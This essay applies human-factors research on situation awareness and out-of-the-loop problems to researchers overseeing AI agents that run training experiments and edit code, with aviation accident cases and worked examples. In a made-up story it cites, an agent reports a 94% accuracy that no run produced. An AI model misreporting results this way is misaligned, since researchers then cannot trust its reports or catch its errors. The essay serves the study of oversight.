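# Loss of situation awareness when AI agents run experiments and change code

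## Situation awareness and research done with AI agents

Situation awareness means that a person knows the relevant facts of a changing situation, understands what they mean, and anticipates what comes next. The term comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and many of its best-known cases come from aircraft cockpits. It now matters to research computing because researchers, particularly at AI companies, hand more and more of their experiments and code changes to AI agents. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to plan and carry out several steps, such as editing files and launching jobs, without a person directing each one. Agents can get a lot done while nobody watches, so the person in charge can lose track of what is running, with which settings, and what has changed since yesterday.

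A researcher might leave four agents working on a language model at seven in the evening. One agent is comparing five values of the learning rate, a setting that controls how fast the model changes during training. Another is speeding up the code that feeds text to the model. A third tests the trained models, and the fourth restarts jobs that crash. At eight the next morning, the researcher finds fourteen finished jobs, three restarted ones, nine changes to the code, and a note from an agent recommending the second-highest learning rate. Before acting on that note, the researcher needs to know whether all five rates were tested with the same code and whether the restarted jobs resumed where they stopped or began again. The researcher also needs to know what the nine changes were and whether any job still running is based on a result that has since turned out to be wrong.

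A run is one execution of a training or evaluation program. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Evaluation measures how well the resulting model does on a test. What a run does depends on its configuration, which is every setting that affects it, including the settings someone typed in, the defaults nobody typed, the version of the data and the versions of the installed software. Because of the defaults, two runs launched with the same command a week apart can differ if someone upgraded a software library in between.

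A commit is a saved snapshot of the code, with an identifier and usually a short message about what changed. A diff lists the differences between two versions line by line, so researchers read it to find out what an agent did to a file. A model checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Training can resume from the last checkpoint after a crash. Evaluation programs also load checkpoints, so a test score can come from a training run that nobody has looked at.

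Experiment state consists of which runs exist at a given moment, what each has done so far, the configuration and code behind each, and which results depend on which. The dependencies are easy to lose track of. Suppose the agent working on the data code committed its change at two in the morning, after three of the five learning rates had finished. The last two then ran on the new code, which drops the longest documents. No run crashed, and the diff looks sensible on its own. But the researcher now has three learning rates tested on one dataset and two on another, and may see no sign of this in the loss curves or the agent's note.

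### Perception, comprehension and projection

*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), by the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, sets out the theory behind the usual definition of situation awareness, which dates from 1988. The definition has three levels: perception of "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space" (level 1), comprehension of what those elements mean (level 2), and projection of "their status in the near future" (level 3).

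For a training run, a level 1 question is "which learning rate is it using?" Finding the answer may take some digging, since it could be in a configuration file, a default in the code, or a command that an agent typed. A level 2 question is "is this loss curve normal for that rate?" A loss curve plots the loss against the number of training steps, and researchers judge one by comparing it with other runs, on a screen or from memory. A level 3 question is "will it diverge before morning?" A run diverges when its loss climbs out of control instead of falling, which usually wastes the computing time that follows.

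Projection requires knowing more than a run's current state, as a toy case shows. Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and its loss is ½*aw*², where *a* measures how sharply the loss curves. Each training step with learning rate *η* replaces *w* with (1 − *ηa*)*w*. The weight shrinks toward zero, its best value, as long as *η* stays below 2/*a*, and grows with every step above that threshold. If *a* is 25, the threshold is 0.08. Many configurations start with a low learning rate and raise it gradually early in training. A run on its way up to 0.1 looks healthy at 0.05, but once the rate passes 0.08, any small error grows with each step. A researcher who checks in at 0.05 will answer the first two questions correctly and the third wrongly, unless they also know the schedule. Real networks have billions of weights and a curvature that shifts during training, so people rely on how similar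 runs behaved instead of calculating the threshold from a formula.

That store of experience is part of what Endsley means by a mental model, a person's working idea of how a system behaves. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, the slides of a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society in 2000, Endsley says the mental model directs attention and supplies comprehension and projection. So a researcher with an outdated model of an experiment may look at the wrong numbers, which is a worse problem than misreading the right ones. The 1995 paper presents attention and working memory as critical limits on what an operator can take in and interpret.

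A person can have one level of situation awareness and lack another. The slides describe the crash of a Boeing 757 flying from Miami to Cali, Colombia, with a highly experienced crew. The pilots meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, so they entered R, its identifier on their map, into the flight management system, the computer that steers the aircraft along a programmed route. In the computer's database, R stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft banked left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice. They then spent several minutes working out what had happened and turned back toward the right course, descending the whole time. They knew their altitude, but Endsley finds no indication that they had any idea how close the ground was.

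Endsley attributed part of the trouble to the display. It gave good "local" awareness, which serves a single goal, by showing the flight path clearly and accurately. But it left out information such as terrain, so it gave poor "global" awareness, which means keeping track of several goals and knowing which one needs attention now. A dashboard of loss curves can have the same weakness. It may accurately show the progress of the five learning-rate runs but omit that two of them used different data.

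Endsley's list of what pilots need to know about their aircraft's systems includes the current settings, deviations from the correct settings, the effect of settings on performance, and the time and distance left on the remaining fuel. The same list would apply to a training run, with computing budget in place of fuel.

Endsley's review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992 found that poor situation awareness was a major causal factor in 88% of those associated with human error. That figure deserves some caution, since an investigator who knows how a flight ended can nearly always find something the crew should have noticed. Endsley also separates awareness from decisions and performance, so people can choose badly despite good awareness or succeed by luck without it. Mistakes in a training run are easier to recover from than mistakes in flight, because events unfold over hours rather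 than seconds and a researcher can usually stop the run, read the logs and go back to an earlier commit.

### How much work researchers now delegate

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published two sets of figures on its own researchers in the fall of 2026. *Research acceleration* (2026), dated September 6, reports that in mid-August agents ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. Before June, total agent time had been below total human time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that the August figure equals 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, spread over agents running in parallel. The figure doesn't show that one AI did three days of a person's research in a day.

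The number of researchers running four or more agents at once was also rising. OpenAI includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start, when it counts these peaks. Researchers therefore have some agents working for them that they didn't launch and may not know about.

The sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out on November 18. Its figures, as summarized in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), are much higher. Agent runtime averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents. At the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, the median researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August.

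The growth was also sudden. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing median spending close to zero through February, about $50 a day by April, around $150 by June and roughly $600 by late August. Most of the increase came after late July, and Willison's best guess is that staff had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers had only weeks to develop new habits for keeping track of the agents' work.

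Experiments have increased along with agent time. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI links this to the spread of Codex, its coding agent, but adds that its computing capacity also grew a lot over the period, so agents may not account for the whole increase. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, every category of delegated work had grown, and OpenAI singles out technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning remained a tiny share. The growth in monitoring matters for situation awareness because watching a run is one of the usual ways researchers learn what it is doing.

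These figures are company-wide, and usage varies widely between people. In August the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 of AI a day, over ten times the median. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The figures also don't show how common any of this is at universities or smaller companies, where few people could spend $2,400 a day on agents.

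At 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, each researcher has about 46 agent-hours to account for each day. A researcher who spent all eight working hours reading what the agents had done would have about ten and a half minutes per agent-hour. Some agent-hours would need far less time than that, but others might contain a hundred edits.

Runtime and spending measure activity, not awareness. Two researchers might each spend $2,400 a day, but one could give the configuration of every run from memory while the other has read only the agents' notes. Heavy use could accompany better awareness if some agents keep the researcher informed about the others. OpenAI warns that counts of code and experiments are relatively easy to collect but hard to interpret, and its November report lists agent usage under "Inputs." Measuring awareness would require asking researchers about their runs and checking their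 answers against the facts.

The gap matters most when an agent gets stuck or goes wrong and a person has to step in, which OpenAI says still happens often on longer tasks. Endsley lists typical reactions from pilots of automated aircraft, including "What is it doing now?" and "Why is it doing that?" A researcher could ask the same questions about a failed run that one agent configured, on code that another agent rewrote. Two questions for research done this way are what knowledge of their own experiments researchers lose when agents do the work, and how much delay and how many mistakes that loss causes when a person must take over. Human-factors researchers call this difficulty in taking over the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

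## The out-of-the-loop performance problem and the evidence for it

The loop in "out-of-the-loop" is a control loop, in which a person checks what a system is doing, decides on a correction, makes it and sees what happens. Once a machine does all of these steps, the person watching it is out of the loop.

The out-of-the-loop performance problem is that people who supervise automation notice its failures late and perform badly after taking over. In the slides on automated cockpits, Endsley distinguishes detecting that a system has failed from working out what state it is in. Kaber and Endsley (1997) make a similar distinction for industrial plant operators in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. Operators who are not in control are often slower to respond to a malfunction. When they do respond, they may not know which correction to make,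 or may have forgotten how to make it by hand.

Suppose a change to the data code spoils a training run at 1 a.m. The researcher notices at 8 a.m. and has a sound run going by noon, so detection took seven hours and recovery took four. An alarm might have prevented most of the detection delay, but it would have done little to shorten the recovery, which was spent finding out which of nine code changes caused the problem. A researcher who had launched every run by hand might also have been asleep at 1 a.m. and would also have needed some time to find the cause. The out-of-the-loop problem is only the extra delay and extra mistakes that come from not having done the work.

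### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how this happens. It deals mainly with process industries, where engineers had automated normal running and left the operator to handle anything abnormal. Designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the role, but they can't automate everything. The operator is left with the jobs they couldn't automate, which tend to be an odd assortment of difficult ones.

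Taking over requires skill, and skill fades with disuse. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and swings around the target. After a long spell of watching, the experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner. Taking over also calls for more skill than usual, because it is usually needed when something is wrong with the plant. Knowledge fades as well. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could make up for this, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing whether they were right. Former manual operators watched over the automated plants of the time, and there was some concern that the plants were "riding on their skills," which later generations would not have.

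Bainbridge also described "working storage," a concept close to situation awareness. An operator controlling a plant keeps in mind their earlier predictions and decisions as well as the current readings, and uses them to choose what to do next. This knowledge takes time to build, so manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in a hurry must act on very little information. For a researcher, working storage might include knowing that run seven looks odd because it started from an older checkpoint, or that a promising score came from a buggy test.

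Watching for failures is also hard. Citing vigilance studies from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Plants therefore need alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm isn't working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy a number without taking it in. It is also odd to install a machine because it does a job better than the operator and then ask the operator to check its work, since the operator can at best judge whether its decisions look acceptable. A researcher who reads an agent's summary of nine code changes is in much the same position.

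The paper contains no experiment of its own. It draws on other people's studies and industry cases, so it leaves open how much worse people get and which kinds of automation cause the decline.

### An expert system that fails

In *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, Endsley and Kiris (1993) compared ways of displaying the probability that each option an expert system considers is right. An expert system is a program that recommends actions by applying rules. In the study, 45 Air Force pilots and 45 students made decisions with advice from a simulated one. In one problem, a driver was running late and could afford only four gallons of gas. The fastest of three routes would take 2 hours 10 minutes but burn 4.2 gallons. The second would take 20 minutes longer and burn 3.2, and the slowest would take over three hours and burn 3.0. The system gave the second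 route a 63% probability of being right. Endsley and Kiris also warned that if the system resolves the uncertainty by itself, the pilot may lose information that matters later in the flight.

A 1995 study examined how people performed when an expert system failed during a navigation task. Participants had worked with the system at several levels of automation, and their decisions after the failure were slower where their situation awareness had been low. Both awareness and performance after the failure got worse as the level of automation increased, although participants' workload ratings did not differ significantly. Intermediate levels, which left people some part in the decision, preserved awareness and recovery better than full automation.

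The researchers gave three causes for the loss of awareness. One is a mixture of poor vigilance and complacency. Vigilance fails because attention drifts when little happens, and complacency is too much trust in a machine that has worked well so far. Kaber and Endsley note that complacency usually comes with highly reliable automation, and give the example of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed at Detroit in 1987. The crew relied on a system that was supposed to warn them if they had set up the wings wrongly for takeoff. The system failed, the crew did not check by hand, and only one person on board survived.

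People also lose awareness when they go from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route must find and compare the distances, while someone who only accepts or rejects a recommendation can skip most of that. Bainbridge cited memory research suggesting that people retain information better the more they have thought about its meaning, and wondered whether a display could be so clear that operators would learn little from it. In the navigation experiment, passive processing seemed the most likely reason for the fall in awareness.

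The remaining cause is a change in feedback. Bainbridge describes how automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific with a gradually failing engine. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not know about the failure. Once the autopilot was no longer flying the aircraft, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before it recovered. Better instruments might have warned that pilot, but they would help less if an operator had stopped thinking about what the instruments show.

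### Which parts of a task to automate

A machine can take over some parts of a task and leave others, and the effect on recovery may depend on which. Kaber and Endsley use a scheme that divides a task into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Giving each function to a person, a computer or both produces ten levels of automation, including these seven:

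| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
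| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A researcher who picks five learning rates and has an agent launch the runs is using batch processing. If the agent plans the experiments, picks one and launches it while the researcher checks in occasionally, the arrangement is closer to supervisory control.

Kaber and Endsley tested all ten levels on something like a video game. Boxes of various colors and sizes moved toward the center of a screen at different speeds, and players had to eliminate them before they reached it. There were too many to catch, so players needed a strategy. Thirty students each played four ten-minute trials. In two of the trials, the automation cut out three times, for a minute each time, and the student had to play by hand. In the other two, the experimenters froze the game at random moments and asked questions that tested perception, comprehension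 and projection. Endsley calls this method the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique.

In normal play, students did best under action support and batch processing, where the computer helped carry out their choices but left the strategy to them. They dealt with considerably more boxes at these two levels than under manual control, and they also did better than at levels where the computer helped with strategy.

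The same pair's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which appears to describe the same experiment, also reports what happened when the automation failed. Participants recovered less well when the computer had been handling implementation, even though that kind of help had improved normal play the most. Writing code is largely implementation, and it made up most of what OpenAI's researchers delegated to agents in January.

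Two other results were less expected. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer drew up options together than when either did it alone. Automating the choice between options improved performance only slightly, but it reduced workload and raised situation awareness, so awareness does not always fall as the machine does more.

### The lumberjack effect

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend the general rule that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes people cope worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Three of the four researchers published the main evidence for it in 2014, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

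The experiments used different tasks and measures, so the researchers converted the results to ranks. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated, ranked the outcomes from worst to best, and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation that compares the two rankings pair by pair. Tau is +1 if a more automated version always did better and −1 if it always did worse. Versions counted as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

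In an experiment with three versions, the most automated one might beat two that tied. More automation then goes with better performance in two of the three pairs, and the third pair is a tie, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. It would be the same whether the winner was 5% better or twice as good, because tau measures how consistently the results point in one direction, not how large the effects are.

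In routine work, tau averaged 0.51 over 16 experiments. When the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, it averaged −0.34 over nine experiments. For situation awareness, it averaged −0.29 over 11 experiments: five showed a loss, four no effect and two a gain. The evidence that automation helps while it works is therefore much firmer than the evidence on the harm it does afterward.

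An average can also hide the effect of automating one kind of work. In the moving-boxes experiment, the tau for recovery was 0.03, so the overall degree of automation seemed to make no difference, even though this was the experiment in which losing the implementation work harmed recovery.

The trade-off looked sharpest at the point where a machine goes beyond supplying and analyzing information and starts choosing actions. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of this point, tau was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. Only two of the six measured recovery, so the second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The proposed explanation is that people keep better track of a situation when they choose the actions themselves. This fits the idea of passive processing, but not the moving-boxes experiment, in which people had better awareness when the computer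 chose. An agent that edits code and launches runs both chooses actions and implements them, so there is reason for concern whether choosing or implementing matters more.

The meta-analysis also found no degree of automation, across its 18 experiments, up to which the benefits came without drawbacks. This weakened the case for intermediate automation, which had seemed best for preserving awareness and recovery in the navigation experiment.

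### Nuclear crews in a simulator

Most participants in those experiments were students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The predicted changes in workload and performance during failures did not appear.

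Jamieson and Skraaning had already doubted, in an earlier exchange with Kaber, that anyone could use experimental data to predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system. They think simple and complex systems differ in kind. If they are right, results from a game with moving boxes may be of little use in predicting how people will perform on a research project with dozens of runs.

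Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation in the simulator never failed. It was a computerized system that guided crews through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, and it kept working when a valve in the plant failed to close. It might well have helped the crews deal with the valve. The lumberjack effect concerns cases where the automation stops or gives bad advice.

The same distinction applies to research agents. If a disk fills up overnight and an agent helps the researcher find out why the runs stopped, the situation resembles the one in the simulator. If the agent introduced a bug and then recommended a learning rate based on the results, the automation itself has failed. A study of how well agents help with problems like the full disk would not show how well people cope with an agent's own errors.

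Wickens and colleagues also dispute the measure of awareness. The crews showed that they knew which plant readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study had eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to reveal a difference in how they handled failures, and it did not measure routine performance. The crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the predicted pattern, though Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.

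Ratings measure how people feel about a system, which may differ from how they would perform if it failed. A test in which the automation keeps working also cannot refute a claim about what happens when it fails. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they consider it an open question whether the effect applies there.

### Whether lost awareness explains anything

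A more basic objection is that the concepts explain very little. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue in *Human factors and folk models* that human factors is prone to folk models, which are roughly everyday explanations presented as science. Such a model replaces one label with another instead of breaking the concept down into things researchers can measure. No result can prove it wrong, and people soon apply it to situations it was never meant for.

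Dekker and Hollnagel's main example is complacency. An investigator concludes that a pilot missed a failure because the pilot was complacent, then cites the missed failure as evidence of complacency. Critics say that explanations based on situation awareness are circular in the same way. If a researcher acts on a comparison that mixed two datasets, a colleague might explain that the researcher had lost track of the experiment. That may be true, but it adds little to what everyone already knew. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather study the characteristics of people's performance than infer uncertain states of mind.

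Defenders of the concept of situation awareness answer that many experiments support it and that results could prove it wrong. Researchers can measure situation awareness through behavior, physiology and people's own ratings, and distinguish it from performance.

The freeze-and-ask method gives defenders of situation awareness a good argument because it measures awareness before the automation fails. Experimenters pause the task and ask, for example, which box will arrive next. They can then check whether players who give more wrong answers also recover more slowly after the failure. If they don't, lost awareness is a poor explanation of slow recovery.

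The evidence from the 2014 meta-analysis is less clean, because the researchers counted some errors, such as following bad advice from the automation, as signs of poor awareness. The same error is then used as evidence of lost awareness and explained by it, which is close to the circular reasoning in the complacency example. Results from questions asked before a failure therefore deserve more weight than a diagnosis made afterward. The researchers also cautioned that they had too little data to be sure that lost awareness goes with poor recovery.

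### From control rooms to research computing

The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to white-collar work done by AI agents while a person monitors them and may step in. The comparison is natural, but research done with agents shares only some of the conditions of the older experiments.

People supervising AI agents are usually under much less time pressure than the students in the box game, who had a minute of manual control before the automation returned. Bainbridge considered automatic shutdown the straightforward solution wherever it is simple and cheap, as it often is for a training run. She also observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when nobody is hurrying them. Late detection can still cause problems, since a faulty run uses up computing time and other runs may depend on its results before anyone checks them.

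A researcher also has more than one process to watch. The players in the box game had one screen, and the experiments in the meta-analysis gave people at most three tasks. The number of tasks made no apparent difference to the results, but a researcher may have to follow a dozen runs under several agents, each with its own code and history. Keeping track of that many would probably be harder, though these experiments did not test it.

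An agent's failures are also less obvious and less familiar than those in the experiments on recovery, where the automation broke down completely and people had to take over. An agent that has misunderstood the data may keep working and produce a plausible result. The experiments can show how well people recover from an obvious breakdown, but not how long they would take to notice a hidden fault. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously," because a gradual decline is hard to spot. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault in training, so Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general strategies instead of set responses. That advice suits research, where a new method can fail in ways nobody has seen before.

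Researchers have far more expertise than most of the participants did. Someone who has trained models for years may have more in common with the nuclear crews than with students who have just learned a game. But a licensed crew can learn one plant and follow established procedures for it, whereas a researcher's code may change overnight. Many of today's researchers also learned by launching runs and fixing bugs themselves. Like the former manual operators in the first automated plants, they can draw on skills that people who start out supervising agents may never acquire.

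## What researchers lose track of: runs, configurations and recent changes

Before researchers can repair an experiment, they have to find out about its runs, the configuration of each run, and the recent changes to the code. They can easily be right about two of these and wrong about the third, as with the unnoticed data change in the overnight example.

In *Confining Nondeterminism*, Kim and Ailamaki (2026) use a made-up story to argue for a new kind of research software. In the story, a researcher asks an agent whether data augmentation improves an image classifier. Data augmentation means training a model on altered copies of its images, such as flipped or cropped ones. The researcher is looking for an accuracy gain of at least one percentage point. Kim and Ailamaki call these events ordinary, but an invented story can only illustrate how people and agents lose track of an experiment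 and is not evidence of how often this happens.

### Runs

It can be hard to tell even whether a run is still going. A list of jobs shows which programs have not yet exited, but one of them may have been stuck for hours waiting for data. A job marked as finished may have hit a time limit halfway through. To find out whether a run is making progress, someone has to check when it last completed a training step.

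A restarted run that resumed from a checkpoint continued roughly where it stopped, but one that began again may have had much less training than the other runs by morning. In Kim and Ailamaki's story, a run crashes during its twelfth pass through the training data and leaves half-written checkpoints behind. A restart script that tries to load one of these will probably crash too, but then somebody will notice. If the script instead loads an older checkpoint or starts from scratch without reporting it, the run will look healthy despite the lost training.

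A superseded run finished properly, but a later run has replaced it, usually because someone fixed a bug in between. The log doesn't show this because it was complete before anyone found the bug. The old run's score can stay in a results table for weeks beside scores from corrected runs.

Researchers also need to know which checkpoint each result came from. Suppose an evaluation program always loads the newest checkpoint, and it runs at midnight, when training has reached step 40,000 of 100,000. The score in the agent's note is correct for that checkpoint, but a reader could mistake it for the finished model's score.

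One way to track these links is to draw an arrow from each input to whatever a program computed from it. Arrows then run from the data and code to a checkpoint, then to a score, and then to a comparison. When an input changes, everything downstream of it becomes stale, meaning it no longer matches the current inputs. In the story, the researcher improves the file that produces the altered images. This makes the model trained on those images stale, along with its test score and the comparison with the baseline, the model trained without augmentation. The baseline itself is still valid. An agent with no record of the links may rerun everything and waste computing time, or rerun too little and keep an outdated conclusion.

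An agent may report a result that no run produced. At one point the agent reports an accuracy of 94%, which appears in no log, and that figure then goes into the comparison with the baseline. Kim and Ailamaki point out that giving an agent the tools to run an evaluation does not prevent this, because nothing ties the number it writes to a program's output. The researcher would discover this only by looking for the run.

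### Configurations

A configuration file lists the settings that someone wanted, but the run may have used others. Most training programs assemble their settings in layers. They start from the defaults in the code, replace some of them with values from a file, and then replace some of those with options from the launch command. An option that replaces an earlier value is an override. An invented configuration for the baseline in the augmentation study shows how the layers combine:

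| Setting | Default in the code | File | Launch command | Value the run used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.02 | (none) | 0.02 |
| Images per processor | 64 | 32 | (none) | 32 |
| Number of processors | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Random flipping of images | on | (none) | (none) | on |

Someone who reads the file will conclude that the model processed 256 images before each update (8 processors × 32 images). It actually processed 128, because an agent restarted the job at 3 a.m. when only four processors were free. The number of images per update affects which learning rate works best, so this run may no longer be comparable with the others. The file also doesn't mention flipping, which was on by default, so the baseline had some augmentation when it was supposed to have none. This would make augmentation look less useful than it is. Even a careful reader would miss both facts,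 because neither is in the file, where people usually look.

Old configurations are harder still to recover. When a later version of the augmentation lowers accuracy, the researcher in the story tries to go back to the better setup from the previous week. She can recover the code from her chat with the agent, but not the exact library versions or the order of the training data. The restored setup never quite reproduces the old score, and nobody can be sure which version was better. A run record, which stores the code, configuration, data and environment of a run, would have let her settle the question.

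### Mode errors in aviation

Pilots can be wrong about an autopilot's settings in much the same way. A mode is a configuration that determines how a device responds to an input. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is performed in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, treats this as a joint breakdown of person and machine, in which the user has lost track of the configuration and the machine responds to the same input differently depending on the mode.

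A possible example is the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg on January 20, 1992. The crew could set the autopilot's descent as an angle or as a vertical speed. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, pilots used the same control and display window for both modes and switched between them with a button. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33".

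The captain had briefed an angle of 3.3 degrees. At 140 knots, a typical approach speed, that means descending at roughly 820 feet a minute, but the autopilot's target was 3,300 feet a minute. About 45 seconds after starting its descent, the aircraft hit a mountain, and 87 of the 96 people on board died.

The French Commission of Investigation could not establish the cause of the steep descent with certainty. In *Direct Causes of the Accident*, a chapter of its official report, it considered a mix-up of modes or a wrongly set value "quite probable" and a fault in the control panel very improbable. It was more certain that neither pilot noticed the aircraft descending four times too fast, with its nose abnormally low and its speed increasing. A late change of approach had suddenly given them a lot to do, and both concentrated on the horizontal path and left the vertical path entirely to the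 autopilot. The name of the active mode was displayed beside the number, so the crew had the information they needed.

The Commission of Investigation recommended showing the value in unambiguous units and repeating it on each pilot's main flight display. After a later update, a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-3300".

The commission also criticized the crew for communicating little and not checking each other's work, so the accident alone doesn't show that other crews would have missed the error, but an experiment suggests that many would. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, had 12 airline pilots fly simulated approaches in the angle mode. During one approach, an experimenter triggered the vertical-speed mode instead. Ten pilots failed to detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft had strayed significantly from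 its path. The sample was small, and the study tested whether pilots notice a wrong mode, not how often they select one.

A training program can create the same trap if the meaning of one setting depends on another. Suppose an agent last week turned on an option that multiplies the learning rate by the number of processors. A researcher who now types 0.02 for a run on four processors, expecting to get 0.02, makes a mode error and gets 0.08. The flipped images in the baseline are a different kind of mistake. The researcher had a false belief about a setting that nobody had touched, and nobody gave the program an instruction that it interpreted in an unexpected way.

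*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and having difficulty with prediction. These correspond closely to perception, comprehension and projection. Mode errors also share some causes with lost situation awareness. Sarter's *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks* names poor feedback and inadequate mental models of the automation among the main contributors to mode errors, which began to be reported on modern flight decks in the late 1980s.

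Modes can also change without human input. An autopilot switches modes as the aircraft reaches a preset altitude, and some training programs reduce the number of images per update when memory runs out. So someone who remembers every setting they entered can still be wrong about the current ones.

Researchers have more time than pilots to find a mistake, but they may get less warning. The Strasbourg crew could have noticed several physical signs of trouble, while a run with the wrong learning rate may produce an ordinary-looking loss curve and a slightly disappointing score. No one then has an obvious reason to look for the error, and it may end up in a published table.

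### Recent changes

When an agent renames a setting or changes the data format, it may have to edit a dozen files, and anyone reading the diff has to work out which edits belong together. A diff also cannot show a line that should have changed and didn't, so to judge whether an edit is complete, a researcher has to know which other files depend on the changed code.

Recent changes are harder to track when two agents work at once. In the augmentation study, one agent adjusts the learning-rate schedule while another reorganizes the code that loads the data. Both edit the main training file, and one silently overwrites the other's work. Version control, the software that stores commits, usually catches such conflicts if each agent works on its own copy, but it can't help much if they share one.

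It also doesn't catch edits to different files that conflict in meaning. Image files usually store brightness as a number from 0 to 255, and programs often divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. Suppose one agent adds this division to the data-loading code and another adds it to the training file. Each diff is correct by itself, but together they make the program divide twice, so no value is larger than 1/255, or about 0.004. The run may not crash, and the model may still learn something from the nearly black images. To notice the error, a researcher who reviewed the two changes a few hours apart would have to remember the first while reading the second.

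A change can also be lost later. The researcher in the story finds a mistake in how the evaluation prepares its images and has the agent fix it. A week later, after the software has replaced most of their chat with a summary, the agent rewrites that part of the code from memory and the mistake returns. She remembers the fix, so she has a good reason not to check for the mistake.

### An interrupted change to the data split

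The most instructive episode in the story is an unfinished edit. Machine-learning researchers divide their data into a training set and a test set, and a particular division is called a split. They keep the test set out of training so they can measure how well the model handles examples it has never seen.

A researcher interrupts an agent when it has changed only one of the two files needed to switch the project to a new train/test split. The training program now uses the new split, while the evaluation program still uses the old one. Some images from the old test set are in the new training set, so the model is tested partly on images it was trained on. Both programs run without errors, but Kim and Ailamaki call every accuracy produced afterward "quietly meaningless."

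An invented calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the model has trained on 40% of the test images and gets 99% of those right, but only 80% of the rest. The reported accuracy is

0.4 × 99% + 0.6 × 80% = 87.6%.

The accuracy on new images is 80%, so the mix-up has added 7.6 points in a study that was looking for an improvement of one point, and the resulting 87.6% doesn't look suspicious. The overlap could also be larger than 40%. If a new split puts a random 80% of all images into the training set, it will include about 80% of the old test images, and the same accuracies on seen and new images would give a score of 95.2%.

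The error can also reverse the study's conclusion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that augmentation raises accuracy on new images from 80% to 82%. It also makes memorizing harder, so the augmented model gets 95% of its training images right, compared with 99% for the baseline. If the researcher trains and tests both models after the interruption, the augmented one scores 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 82% = 87.2%, slightly below the baseline's 87.6%. If the baseline ran before the interruption, it scored 80%, and augmentation seems to add 7.2 points instead of the true two.

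The researcher knew she had stopped the agent, which was a clue. To use it, she needed to know which split each program was reading, understand that the mismatch spoiled the test, and foresee that every later comparison would have the same problem. A crash would have forced her to investigate all of this.

Restarting from the last checkpoint would not help, since the two files would still not match. She has to either finish the change or undo it. Either way, she will need to retrain some models because the test set will contain images they trained on. Finishing the change affects her older models, and undoing it affects the models she trained after the interruption.

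### Program comprehension, cognitive debt and skill

The researcher in this episode did not know the current state of the two programs, though she may have understood both perfectly well. People who worry about AI-written code often describe a different loss, in which nobody understands the code.

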